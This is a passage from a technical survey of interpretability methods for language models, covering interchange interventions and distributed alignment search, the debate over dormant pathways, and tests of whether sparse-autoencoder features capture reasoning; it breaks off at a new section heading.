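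Their formal domain groups logic, arithmetic and code together, whereas removing Kean and Boix-Adsera's syllogism subspace left multiplication intact. Both results can be true, because two tasks can share some of the neurons that process a problem while their results pass to later layers along different directions.

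## Swapping a subspace between inputs

Retention and ablation can show that a model depends on a subspace, but not what the subspace represents. The syllogism subspace from the previous section could hold an inference or its verdict. We can test which by copying the subspace's contents from one input to another, because the two hypotheses predict different outputs.

Swapping a subspace between inputs is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the model on a source input and a base input, and replaces the part of the base activation that lies in the subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation.

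Yuan and Su patched activations in the same way, but they measured how closely the output matched the original, so a patch with no effect would pass. A test of causal faithfulness requires the output to change to the value the hypothesis predicts.

### Writing the hypothesis as a small program

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a task with two steps of comparison. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. A natural program for this task, which they call a causal model, has two intermediate truth values:

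L = (w = x), R = (y = z), answer = (L = R)

Suppose the base input is (A, A, B, B), so L and R are both true and the answer is True. In the source input, (A, B, C, D), both are false and the answer is also True. If a subspace holds L, copying it from source to base makes L false and leaves R true, so the network should now answer False, although it would answer True for either input alone. A second source, (A, B, C, C), distinguishes between the remaining possibilities.

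| What the copied subspace holds | Answer with source (A, B, C, D) | Answer with source (A, B, C, C) |
|---|---|---|
| L | False | False |
| R | False | True |
| The final answer | True | False |

### Distributed alignment search

Earlier work looked for such variables in sets of neurons. Geiger and colleagues built a small network that shows how this can fail. It computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden units hold the vector (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers True when the sum of the hidden values exceeds 1.8. The input (1, 1) gives hidden values of (0.60, 1.28), and (0, 1) gives (−0.34, 0.94).

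Copying p from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should produce True. Copying the first hidden unit instead gives (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, so the network answers False. If we undo the rotation first, the hidden values are (1, 1) and (0, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1) and the answer is True, so the network represents p separately, though not in a single neuron.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation when nobody knows it beforehand:

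1. The experimenter writes the program and chooses a variable, a layer and a number of dimensions k.
2. She draws many pairs of inputs and works out what the program would answer if the variable took its value from the source.
3. For each pair, she multiplies both activations by an orthogonal matrix R, overwrites k coordinates of the rotated base with those of the rotated source, rotates back and runs the remaining layers.
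4. Gradient descent adjusts R until the network's answers agree with the program's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs for which the two answers agree.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning only the k directions to swap (the columns of U). *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces a version that also learns k, using a mask.

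Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network with 16 neurons per layer on the comparison task. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for L and R with an IIA of 1.00, while a search over sets of neurons reached only 0.60. By the third layer, the DAS score had fallen to chance (0.50), as expected if the network had already combined L and R. A rival program that stores only the identity of w scored between 0.50 and 0.53 in every layer. All these scores were measured on the same pairs used to fit the rotation, so they may be somewhat too high. But the rival program's low scores show that DAS could not find a well-fitting rotation of this small network for every hypothesis.

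A perfect score does not establish that the network has computed the variable. In a second experiment, Geiger and colleagues studied BERT, an older language model, on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a 256-dimensional subspace that behaved exactly like a truth value for whether one word implies the other (IIA 1.00). Within it, they found a smaller subspace that held the identity of the first word (IIA 0.98). They concluded that the larger subspace stored the two words separately. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, even if only a later layer computes it.

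The same search inside the subspace for L scored about 0.50, so that network had stored that two objects matched but not which objects they were. Showing that a subspace holds a reasoning step requires this second search, because a subspace that only stores the premises would pass the first.

### The argument about dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can succeed even when the model doesn't use the subspace.

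1. Swapping along v adds a multiple of v to the base activation. The multiple is the difference between the source and base projections onto v.
2. For the swap to work, the two inputs must therefore differ along v, and movement along v must be able to change the output.
3. Two unrelated directions can supply these properties. A *disconnected* direction varies with the input, but no later part of the model reads it. A *dormant* direction can change the output, but stays almost constant on ordinary inputs.
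4. If v is the normalised sum of the two, the difference along the disconnected direction determines how far the swap pushes the activation along the dormant one.
5. The output can then change as the hypothesis predicts, through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. So a successful swap does not establish that v carries the variable in ordinary runs.

Their illustration has two dimensions. The horizontal axis is disconnected, and the vertical axis is dormant, with a value of zero on all ordinary inputs. The base is (1, 0), the source is (−1, 0), and the output is three times the vertical value. The swap is along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2. The source's projection onto v is −1/√2 and the base's is 1/√2, so the swap adds −√2 · v = (−1, −1) to the base.

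| What the experimenter swaps | Resulting activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Horizontal direction only | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Vertical direction only | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Both, so the whole activation | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The direction (1, 1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −3 |

Only the swap along the diagonal has an effect, and it produces an activation that no ordinary input does.

Makelov and colleagues expect such directions to be common inside MLP blocks. In GPT-2 small, an MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations cannot affect anything later, though many of them still vary with the input.

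### Results on names and facts

Makelov and colleagues looked for a real case in indirect object identification, the name-completion task that Li and Janson also used. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave something to someone, the model should complete it with "Mary". According to earlier work on GPT-2 small, a few attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and other heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but seemed to contribute little.

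They used DAS to find one direction for name position in that MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the component along each direction between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. A successful swap makes the model choose the repeated name. They measured how much the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one, where 100 per cent means no preference remained on average.

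| What they swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the repeated name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Its readable part only | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Learned stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Its readable part only | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The "readable part" of the direction is what remains after removing its disconnected component. No direction in the residual stream is disconnected from all later components, so in that case the researchers kept the part that three of the name-copying heads could read.

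The MLP direction fits the dormant-pathway account. Most of its effect depends on a component that cannot reach the output, and swapping the whole MLP activation does not help. The stream direction keeps nearly all its effect in both comparisons. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used new names, objects, places and templates.

Makelov and colleagues also repeated the MLP search with random weights. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change caused by the swap. The search found a direction with an even larger effect. This is their strongest evidence, since such a direction cannot depend on anything the MLP learned.

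In GPT-2 XL, they found MLP directions that changed recalled facts, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Again, the effect disappeared without the disconnected component, and swapping the whole MLP activation had little effect. They connected this to ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing an MLP's output weights. In layers 20 to 35, one-dimensional interventions closely reproduced ROME's edits, but lost almost all of their effect without the disconnected component. This could explain why ROME also works in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

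### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as ordinary discoveries about distributed representations. Activations vary with the inputs, and that variation can include directions that later layers ignore. Even a useful direction may therefore have a large disconnected component.

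They support this with a toy network from Makelov and colleagues, which copies a number x through three hidden units with values (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit is therefore disconnected, and the second is dormant because its value is always 0. With x = 1 for the base and 5 for the source, swapping the third unit changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Swapping along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives hidden values of (3, 2, 1) and again an output of 5. Makelov and colleagues call only this second swap illusory. Wu and colleagues calculate that removing the disconnected component from the third unit's direction reduces the output after the swap from 5 to 1.8, so the test would reject the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

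That figure depends on leaving the shortened direction at less than length one. The projection formula requires length one, and rescaling the direction gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The swap then gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so the third unit passes. But the supposedly illusory direction has the same readable part and also passes. The test therefore cannot separate the two directions in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' broader point. Swapping the toy network's whole hidden state produces the full effect, which is an important difference from the MLP in GPT-2.

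Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. They consider the search a failure because swapping the subspace it found changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, although the model gets 91.6 per cent of the sentences right. They add that a reduction in preference can look large when nothing important has changed. If the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for it halves but the answer stays the same.

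This objection is weaker for the odds GPT-2 actually assigns. The model starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the correct name, and cutting the log odds by 46.7 per cent would reduce them to between 6 and 7 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components usually share such a signal, so one component can matter without changing the answer by itself.

The criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. The experiment fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. It tested only the hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer, which almost any successful swap would confirm. Wu and colleagues would instead train on many examples and test on different ones.

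### What would tell the cases apart

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name-position search, they obtained an IIA of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP. The two groups still disagree about whether an effect counts as part of the model's computation if it appears only when an intervention separates two things that normally change together.

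In the two-dimensional example, swapping along (1, 1)/√2 changes the output by −3, and swapping along (1, −1)/√2 changes it by +3. The activation can be described as containing two causal signals that always cancel, or as containing no signal. Makelov and colleagues concede that the first description is possible, but find it implausible that it holds for every MLP that lies between a component that writes a signal and one that reads it. The experiment with random weights favours their view on where a model stores something, but the hidden pathway is a real finding about what interventions could make a model do.

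Several checks help to distinguish a dormant pathway from a variable in normal use.

| Check | Dormant pathway | Variable in normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation at the same place | Little effect | Effect of similar size |
| Swap only the readable part, rescaled to length one | Effect mostly disappears | Effect mostly remains |
| Compare the altered activation with ordinary ones | Unusual values along the readable part | Values within the usual range |

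None of these tests is conclusive alone. The second gives the wrong answer on the toy network, and real signals that cancel each other would fail the first. Tracing which components write to the direction and which read from it provides further evidence.

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position must pass through it. But searching there can still give misleading results. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare swapping learned directions with swapping the whole stream at the same place. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of the stream add up to the effect of swapping all of it. If swapping the whole stream changes the log odds by 10 and swapping one direction changes them by 30, swapping everything else must change them by about −20.

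Such excesses are common. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on a task about the sentiment of film reviews, a DAS direction just before the output had three times the effect of the whole stream. Swapping the whole stream at that point has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. Across 14 models, Tanyel and Ayvaz brought the learned effect close to this true effect by training the direction to match it instead of rewarding larger changes. DAS also found effects earlier in the network, at places where swapping the whole stream had no statistically significant effect. The stream direction for name position also slightly exceeds the whole stream, with a reduction of 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 per cent. When a learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation, part of that effect may come from the training objective, so the larger effect is not better evidence for a variable.

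### When the map can be anything

All these searches use straight directions, but the general definition of an alignment between a program and a network does not require them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes a procedure in which an invertible function splits the activation into one part for each variable and one for everything irrelevant. The experimenter swaps a part between inputs, then applies the inverse function to get back an activation.

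*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if this function may be arbitrarily complex, any network can match any program perfectly. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that the layers above can produce every possible output. These assumptions suggest that the function can identify each input from its activation and compute L and R itself. After the swap, its inverse can select an activation that leads to the required answer. The network then only has to keep its inputs distinct, because the function does the reasoning.

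Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. On the name task, nonlinear maps reached an IIA of 100 per cent in language models with random weights. Nonlinear maps also aligned the smallest trained Pythia models with a program for the task, although these models cannot solve it. On Geiger and colleagues' comparison task, nonlinear maps scored over 80 per cent in untrained networks. They also removed the first layer's advantage, which had looked like evidence about where the network computes L and R. Hewitt and Liang similarly found that a large enough probe could learn almost any labels.

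As a Pythia model was trained, however, simpler maps became enough for a perfect score. The complexity a map needs may therefore be more informative about a model than the best score any map can reach, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy.

Restricting the map to rotations avoids the theorem, and so far it seems to exclude little. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. This may be partly because most searches consider only linear subspaces. Linearity also does not remove the problem entirely. Geiger and colleagues found that ordinary DAS failed on small untrained networks, but its accuracy rose above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional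 input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model is therefore a useful control even for linear subspaces.

### Subspaces with explained contents

The case for a subspace is stronger when researchers can explain how the model writes to it and reads from it. They can nearly do this for the residual stream direction for name position. Makelov and colleagues separately calculated which direction would most strongly shift the name-copying heads' attention from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one found by DAS, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The researchers also found that the heads already thought to produce the position signal write to the DAS direction. Both findings agree with the evidence from swapping.

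In *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces*, Hu, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 8B examples in which each answer was the input plus the same unstated number, which the model had to infer and add to a new input. They traced most of this ability to three attention heads, whose relevant signals lay in a six-dimensional subspace. Four dimensions tracked the units digit and two tracked overall size. They also found that later examples could suppress errors in the signals from earlier ones.

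This account can be used to predict the result of a partial swap. Suppose the examples in the base prompt add 13 and those in the source prompt add 27. Copying only the four dimensions that encode the units digit from the source to the base should make the model add 17, so an input of 40 should produce 57. Neither prompt alone would produce 57, nor would copying a subspace that stored only the final answer.

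## Reasoning features in learned dictionaries

In the searches described so far, researchers start from a label, paired texts or a hypothesis and look for directions that fit. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and researchers then look for ones related to reasoning. Labels cannot affect which directions the SAE learns, but researchers still use them to choose which ones to report.

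### How an SAE learns its dictionary

An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into m strengths:

x = ReLU(Eh + c)

Here E is a matrix, c is a constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder uses these strengths in the dictionary formula to produce a reconstruction, ĥ = b + x₁W₁ + … + xₘWₘ. Each direction Wᵢ, together with its strength xᵢ, is an SAE feature. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses 65,536 features for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model whose residual stream has 3,584 coordinates.

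Training adjusts both parts to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|x₁| + |x₂| + … + |xₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, pushes the strengths towards zero. The directions usually have a fixed length of one, since otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller.

The L1 penalty also weakens features that should be active. If h − b = 3W₁ and λ = 1, the loss is lowest at x₁ = 2.5 instead of 3. When the feature directions are perpendicular, the penalty reduces every strength by λ/2 and sets those below λ/2 to zero. A Top-K SAE avoids this bias by keeping the K largest strengths, setting the rest to zero and minimising only the reconstruction error. Cheng and colleagues lowered K from 200 to 20 during training.

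Both versions reward only rebuilding activations from a few directions at a time, so a feature need not correspond to a concept or affect the model's output.

### Choosing features that look like reasoning

The most common way to find reasoning features is contrastive selection. Researchers run the model on reasoning text and on other text, then rank the features by how much more active they are on the reasoning text. This resembles the difference of means, but it compares the two sets of text one feature at a time.

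In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) observed that reasoning models consistently use certain words. Their measure, ReasonScore, ranks features by how strongly they activate on those words compared with the other tokens in a reasoning text. They interpret the features they find this way as reasoning features. *Resa* (2025) defines a reasoning feature as one that activates at the two markers that open and close the model's thinking, and nowhere else in the prompt.

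Features can also be chosen based on the words they make the model produce, as in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026). The paper compares these features with those chosen by ReasonScore, testing whether steering with a feature (adding its direction while the model writes) controls a reasoning strategy.

| Selection method | Llama 8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Qwen3-8B (%) |
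|---|---|---|
| ReasonScore | 33 | 27 |
| Effect on output words | 61 | 52 |

ReasonScore therefore finds some features that change how a model writes out its reasoning, although most of the features it selected failed this test. Selecting features by output words has an advantage here if strategies such as backtracking are easy to recognise from words like "wait".

Some studies also report that steering improves accuracy. *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports gains of 3.34 and 4.80 per cent on two mathematics benchmarks for a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It reports no significant gain on a third benchmark for any of three models. The solutions also became longer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) reports that steering a similar model with a feature for expressions of surprise or realisation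 gave higher accuracy than steering with randomly selected features, including other conversational ones.

Both results suggest that SAE features can be useful for controlling a model, but they do not establish that a feature encodes part of an inference. A feature that makes the model write "wait" may give other parts of the network more text in which to detect a mistake.

### Swapping features from a chain of thought into a direct answer

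In *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein tested whether features from a chain-of-thought prompt help a model that has to answer directly. They gave GSM8K problems to two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. One prompt included three examples with step-by-step solutions, and the other contained only the problem.

The researchers encoded the layer 2 activations at the last token of the direct-answer and chain-of-thought prompts. They then replaced K of the feature strengths from the direct-answer run with those from the chain-of-thought run, decoded the result and ran the remaining layers. They measured the effect as the change in the log-probability of the correct answer.

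In the larger model, copying the 20 features that differed most between the runs usually raised the score. With the larger of two dictionaries, copying just two features raised it by more than 3.2, a roughly 25-fold increase in probability if the logarithm is natural. In the smaller model, copying features had unreliable effects and often lowered the probability. Chen and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought prompts produce causally effective features only in sufficiently large models.

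Randomly chosen features often worked better than the ones that differed most. Chen and colleagues report an improvement from 1.2 to 4.3 in this comparison and infer that the useful information is spread across many moderately active features. If so, ranking features by how much they differ does not find a small set that carries the reasoning.

The random result may instead come from replacing the original activation with an imperfect SAE reconstruction. The smaller dictionary for the 2.8-billion-parameter model has 10,240 features, and according to the setup, the random features are drawn from all of them. If 100 are active on a token, a random set of 20 contains only about 0.2 active features on average, so most swaps would replace zeros with zeros. Decoding the direct-answer features without swapping any would measure the effect of reconstruction alone. But Chen and colleagues elsewhere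 describe the random features as ones activated by the chain-of-thought prompt, which would make this explanation less likely.

They also trained separate dictionaries for the two kinds of prompt, and they do not specify in the main text which one encodes the swapped activations. Feature 17 in one dictionary has no particular relation to feature 17 in the other, so the swap is meaningful only if the same dictionary encodes both runs. The prompts also differ in length and in whether they show what an answer looks like. Since the swap happens before the model has written any steps, it could transfer information about the expected format instead of a partial solution.

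Cheng and colleagues tested whether reasoning features are necessary in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They suppressed the three features with the largest total activation while the model was thinking. The formatting of formulas and final answers consistently deteriorated, and suppressing one feature also made the text longer and more repetitive. They infer that reasoning and formatting share representations. But they chose the features for their high activation, so the model may need them for most text.

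### A stricter definition of a reasoning feature

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, test whether contrastively selected features respond to reasoning or to the wording that usually accompanies it. They require a genuine reasoning feature to meet three criteria:

1. *Reasoning specificity.* It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
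2. *Non-spurious correlation.* It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
3. *Semantic invariance.* Paraphrases that preserve the logical content do not substantially change its activation.

For the first criterion, they used two collections of written-out reasoning, s1K (difficult mathematics problems) and General Inquiry (questions from many fields). For comparison they used the Pile, a collection of general web text. They took 1,000 pieces of up to 64 tokens from each and recorded each feature's highest activation in each piece. They then calculated Cohen's d:

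d = (average on reasoning text − average on other text) / pooled standard deviation

A d of 1 means the two averages are one standard deviation apart. For each configuration (a combination of model, layer and dataset), they kept the 100 features with the highest d as candidates. The candidates' average d ranged from 0.675 to 1.043 across the 14 main configurations, so they separate the two kinds of text.

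### Inserting a few words

To test the second criterion, Ma and colleagues looked for the tokens, token pairs and token triples on which each candidate was most active in the reasoning text. They inserted three tokens, two pairs or one triple into 500 pieces of web text and compared the candidate's activation with that on unaltered web text. They tried eight ways of inserting them and kept the one with the largest effect. They classified effects as large (d ≥ 0.8), medium (0.5 to 0.8) or small (0.2 to 0.5). They classified candidates as context-dependent if the effect was below 0.2 or not statistically significant.

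| Model and layer | s1K, any effect (%) | s1K, large effect (%) | General Inquiry, any effect (%) | General Inquiry, large effect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 17 | 79 | 54 | 83 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 45 | 23 | 56 | 33 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 27 | 75 | 38 | 64 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 17 | 90 | 58 | 79 | 46 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | 90 | 63 | 78 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 27 | 89 | 66 | 72 | 39 |
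| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layer 19 | 77 | 46 | 59 | 25 |

Across these configurations, 45 to 90 per cent of candidates responded to the inserted words. The range was 43 to 96 per cent in eight further configurations, which covered three other models and two other ranking scores. Random variation cannot explain these rates, because with 500 pieces in each group, a feature unaffected by the words would reach d = 0.2 in under 1 per cent of cases, even with the best of eight methods.

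The inserted words did not always produce as much activation as real reasoning text. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B on s1K, average activation was 416.5 on web text, 549.8 with the inserted words and 558.3 on reasoning text, so the words closed 94 per cent of the gap. But a few very active features can dominate an average. The medians were 26.2, 68.5 and 144.2, which means the words closed only 36 per cent of the gap between medians.

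### Counterexamples written by a language model

Ma and colleagues then tested the context-dependent candidates for semantic invariance, using a random sample of 20 when a configuration had more than 20. They gave Gemini 3 Pro each feature's top tokens and the reasoning texts that activated the feature most, and prompted it to propose what the feature detects.

In each round, Gemini wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted its hypothesis and five paraphrases of the top reasoning texts. A non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above A/2, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if it activated the feature below A/20, where A is the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. The search stopped once it had found three of each, or after ten rounds. Gemini then classified the feature using all the results.

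None of the 248 features tested in the main configurations or the 126 tested in the others qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One feature, for example, was active on a first-person plan for working out how many stickers Jane has left. Gemini activated it with a text about stocking a break room with coffee that contained words such as "effectively" and "thoroughly". Gemini also suppressed the feature by restating the sticker problem as a plain subtraction.

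Ma and colleagues also steered Gemma 3 12B at layer 22 with the three features that ranked highest on s1K. They tested the model on AIME (a mathematics competition) and GPQA (a set of difficult science questions).

| Benchmark | No steering (%) | Feature 1053 (%) | Feature 0 (%) | Feature 578 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| GPQA | 37.9 | 13.6 | 20.2 | 33.3 |

The largest of these changes is a fall of 24 points, though their abstract describes the changes as minimal. Two of the GPQA scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that steering disrupted the model's answers more generally. They tested only one strength, twice the feature's highest activation on reasoning text. A push that large could damage the model whatever the feature represents, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against a role in reasoning.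 Testing weaker pushes, and random directions of the same length, would be more informative.

### Why sparsity could favour a cue word

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about how an L1 penalty could lead an SAE to represent a cue word instead of the reasoning around it. They model an activation on reasoning text as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue such as "wait". The vector g stands for everything that varies between reasoning texts. It lies in n other directions, all perpendicular to v₁ and to each other, and its coordinates are independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1/n. The expected squared length of b·g is therefore b², however large n is.

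The dictionary contains exactly these n + 1 directions, so it could reconstruct h perfectly without a penalty. With the penalty, each strength shrinks by λ/2, and anything smaller becomes zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2. The rest of the activation has a typical strength of only b/√n in each direction, so for large n nearly all of it falls below the threshold. If u = λ√n/(2b), the theorem states that

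expected recovered energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2)/u

where the recovered energy is the sum of the squared strengths in the n directions. The proof also gives the exact value, which is lower than the bound. For λ/b = 0.2, the results are as follows.

| Directions n | u | Bound, share of b² (%) | Exact value, share of b² (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48 | 15 |
| 400 | 2 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3 | 0.04 |

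A cue with a = b would keep 81 per cent of its energy in every row. Under these assumptions, an SAE would represent the cue well but lose nearly all the variation in the reasoning.

The result depends on how g is spread across the directions as well as on how many there are. Suppose each text instead used only one of the 900 directions, with strength b. The reasoning would have the same energy and still span 900 dimensions, but the SAE would keep 81 per cent of it, the same share it keeps of the cue. If reasoning consists of many distinct steps that occur a few at a time, an SAE may represent it well.

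The theorem also fixes the dictionary in advance, whereas a real SAE learns its directions and can place them along common patterns in the data. Ma and colleagues prove a similar but weaker result for Top-K, which caps the recovered energy at 38 per cent when K = 20 and there are 900 directions. The Gemma 3 dictionaries in their experiments use a third method, a penalty on the number of active features. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for the experiments, not as a description of SAE training.

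### How far the negative result goes

The word-insertion test would reject a feature that responds both to reasoning and to the words that usually accompany it. Models learn from text in which "therefore" often introduces a conclusion, so a feature involved in drawing conclusions might also respond to the word. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not rule out such mixed features.

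The counterexamples depend heavily on Gemini's labels. The activation thresholds are objective, but Gemini labels whether a text involves reasoning and whether a paraphrase preserves it. Some of these labels are debatable. Its non-reasoning examples include a text in which a writer plans how to describe a piece of software, starting with the inputs and then the calculation. Many of its paraphrases turn a plan for solving a problem into a report of the solution. A feature for planning the next step should activate on the software text and stay inactive on the report, but the test would count both results as failures. Human raters who did not know the activations could check the labels.

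Ten rounds also gave Gemini up to 50 attempts at each type of counterexample, and only three had to succeed. If each attempt had a 10 per cent chance of succeeding, Gemini would find at least three false positives 89 per cent of the time. But for the 153 features with reported counts, 75 per cent of searches ended within two rounds, so at least three of ten attempts of each type had succeeded. If Gemini's labels are right, most of these features therefore have common exceptions.

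Ma and colleagues do not describe a positive control, meaning a test of the same procedure on a feature that should pass. Such a control could use a small network with a known intermediate variable, such as those Geiger and colleagues trained to compare pairs of objects. It could also use a feature for a simpler concept, such as whether a text is in French, with the criteria adapted to it. If those features also failed, the procedure would be too strict to distinguish a real feature from a cue.

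The experiments also cover only one meaning of "reasoning". Comparing written-out solutions with web text finds features for a mode of writing. It provides little evidence about whether any feature encodes an argument's validity or an intermediate result, since both can vary within reasoning text. The 64-token excerpts are also too short to reveal a feature that tracks progress through a long solution.

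Finally, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge, reasoning may be spread across many features, none of which would pass alone. Sets of features are harder to test because their effects may not be additive. In *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, 2026), strengthening one set of features in a model that answers questions about images raised accuracy by 0.37 points, while intervening on that set together with a second one lowered it by 1.71. Zhou concludes that the sets interfere with each other. But the paper used a scale of 2 for the single set and 0.5 for the combined set, and by its formula the first doubles the features while the second halves them. The loss may therefore come from weakening useful features.

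Ma and colleagues' results are strong evidence that a large difference in activation does not identify a reasoning feature, because inserting a few words often reproduces much of that difference. The results are weaker evidence that SAEs contain no reasoning features.

### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Researchers often justify an SAE feature by showing that it has a clear interpretation. They can automate this check by having a language model explain the feature from examples, then measuring how well the explanation predicts when the feature is active on new text.

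In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that such measures did not distinguish dictionaries for transformers with random weights from those for trained models. One likely reason is that a random transformer still starts with a different vector for each token and passes some of that information through its layers. A feature could therefore detect the word "wait" in a network that has learned nothing. A feature with a good explanation responds to something regular in the text, but the model may not have learned to compute it.

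The later *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the dictionary instead of the model. It compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which some parts keep their random starting values. The partly random versions predicted labels from a few features almost as well as the ordinary ones. As with sparse probes, a large enough search can find predictive directions that training did not put there.

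Neither study looked for reasoning features, but both suggest useful controls. For example, researchers could train an SAE on an untrained copy of the model and rank its features on the same reasoning and web texts. If the top 100 features separated the texts about as well as those from the trained model, then separating them would not require learned reasoning.

### Dictionaries whose entries are subspaces

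An ordinary SAE feature has one direction, which is a poor fit for a circular concept such as the months of the year. If only one feature can be active at a time and the error must stay below a tenth of the circle's radius, each direction covers an arc of about 11.5 degrees. The SAE therefore needs 32 features to cover the circle, even though two perpendicular directions would span the plane it lies in.

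Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that the number of directions needed to represent a concept grows rapidly with the concept's dimension and the required accuracy. They also show that an L1 penalty can favour extra directions even when a smaller set could reconstruct the concept exactly.

Their alternative, SASA, replaces single directions with groups of directions. For GPT-2 small, it has 4,096 groups of six. The encoder computes a vector of six numbers for each group, and only the 20 groups with the largest vectors stay active. A penalty also encourages each group to use no more dimensions than it needs. Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA with three ordinary SAEs that had the same number of directions.

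| Measure | Best ordinary SAE (%) | SASA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Cases of a concept family taken over by other features (lower is better) | 46.4 | 23.9 |
| Accuracy in identifying the family member, such as which weekday | 68.9 | 86.2 |
| Model performance preserved after reconstruction | 99.7 | 98.7 |
| Accuracy of automated explanations | 88.4 | 83.2 |

The first row measures how much, on average, other features contribute when a concept's main features do not fully represent it. SASA keeps more of a concept together, but its reconstructions are slightly worse and its groups are harder to explain in a sentence.

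Interventions in Mistral-7B also support the grouping. On prompts that call for a month, removing one group's subspace reduced the probability of a month name from 86.1 to 40.9 per cent, while removing a random group left it at 86.1. Removing a group selected for weekdays similarly reduced the probability of a weekday name from 90.0 to 45.2 per cent.

The published experiments cover months, countries, colours and similar families, but no reasoning tasks. The main advantage for reasoning is that variation within a group does not count against the limit on active units. This removes the disadvantage in Ma and colleagues' theorem as long as the variation fits in one group. Six directions could hold several premises or a small intermediate result, but not variation across hundreds of dimensions. Contrastive selection could still pick a group that detects typical phrases.

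### The J-space

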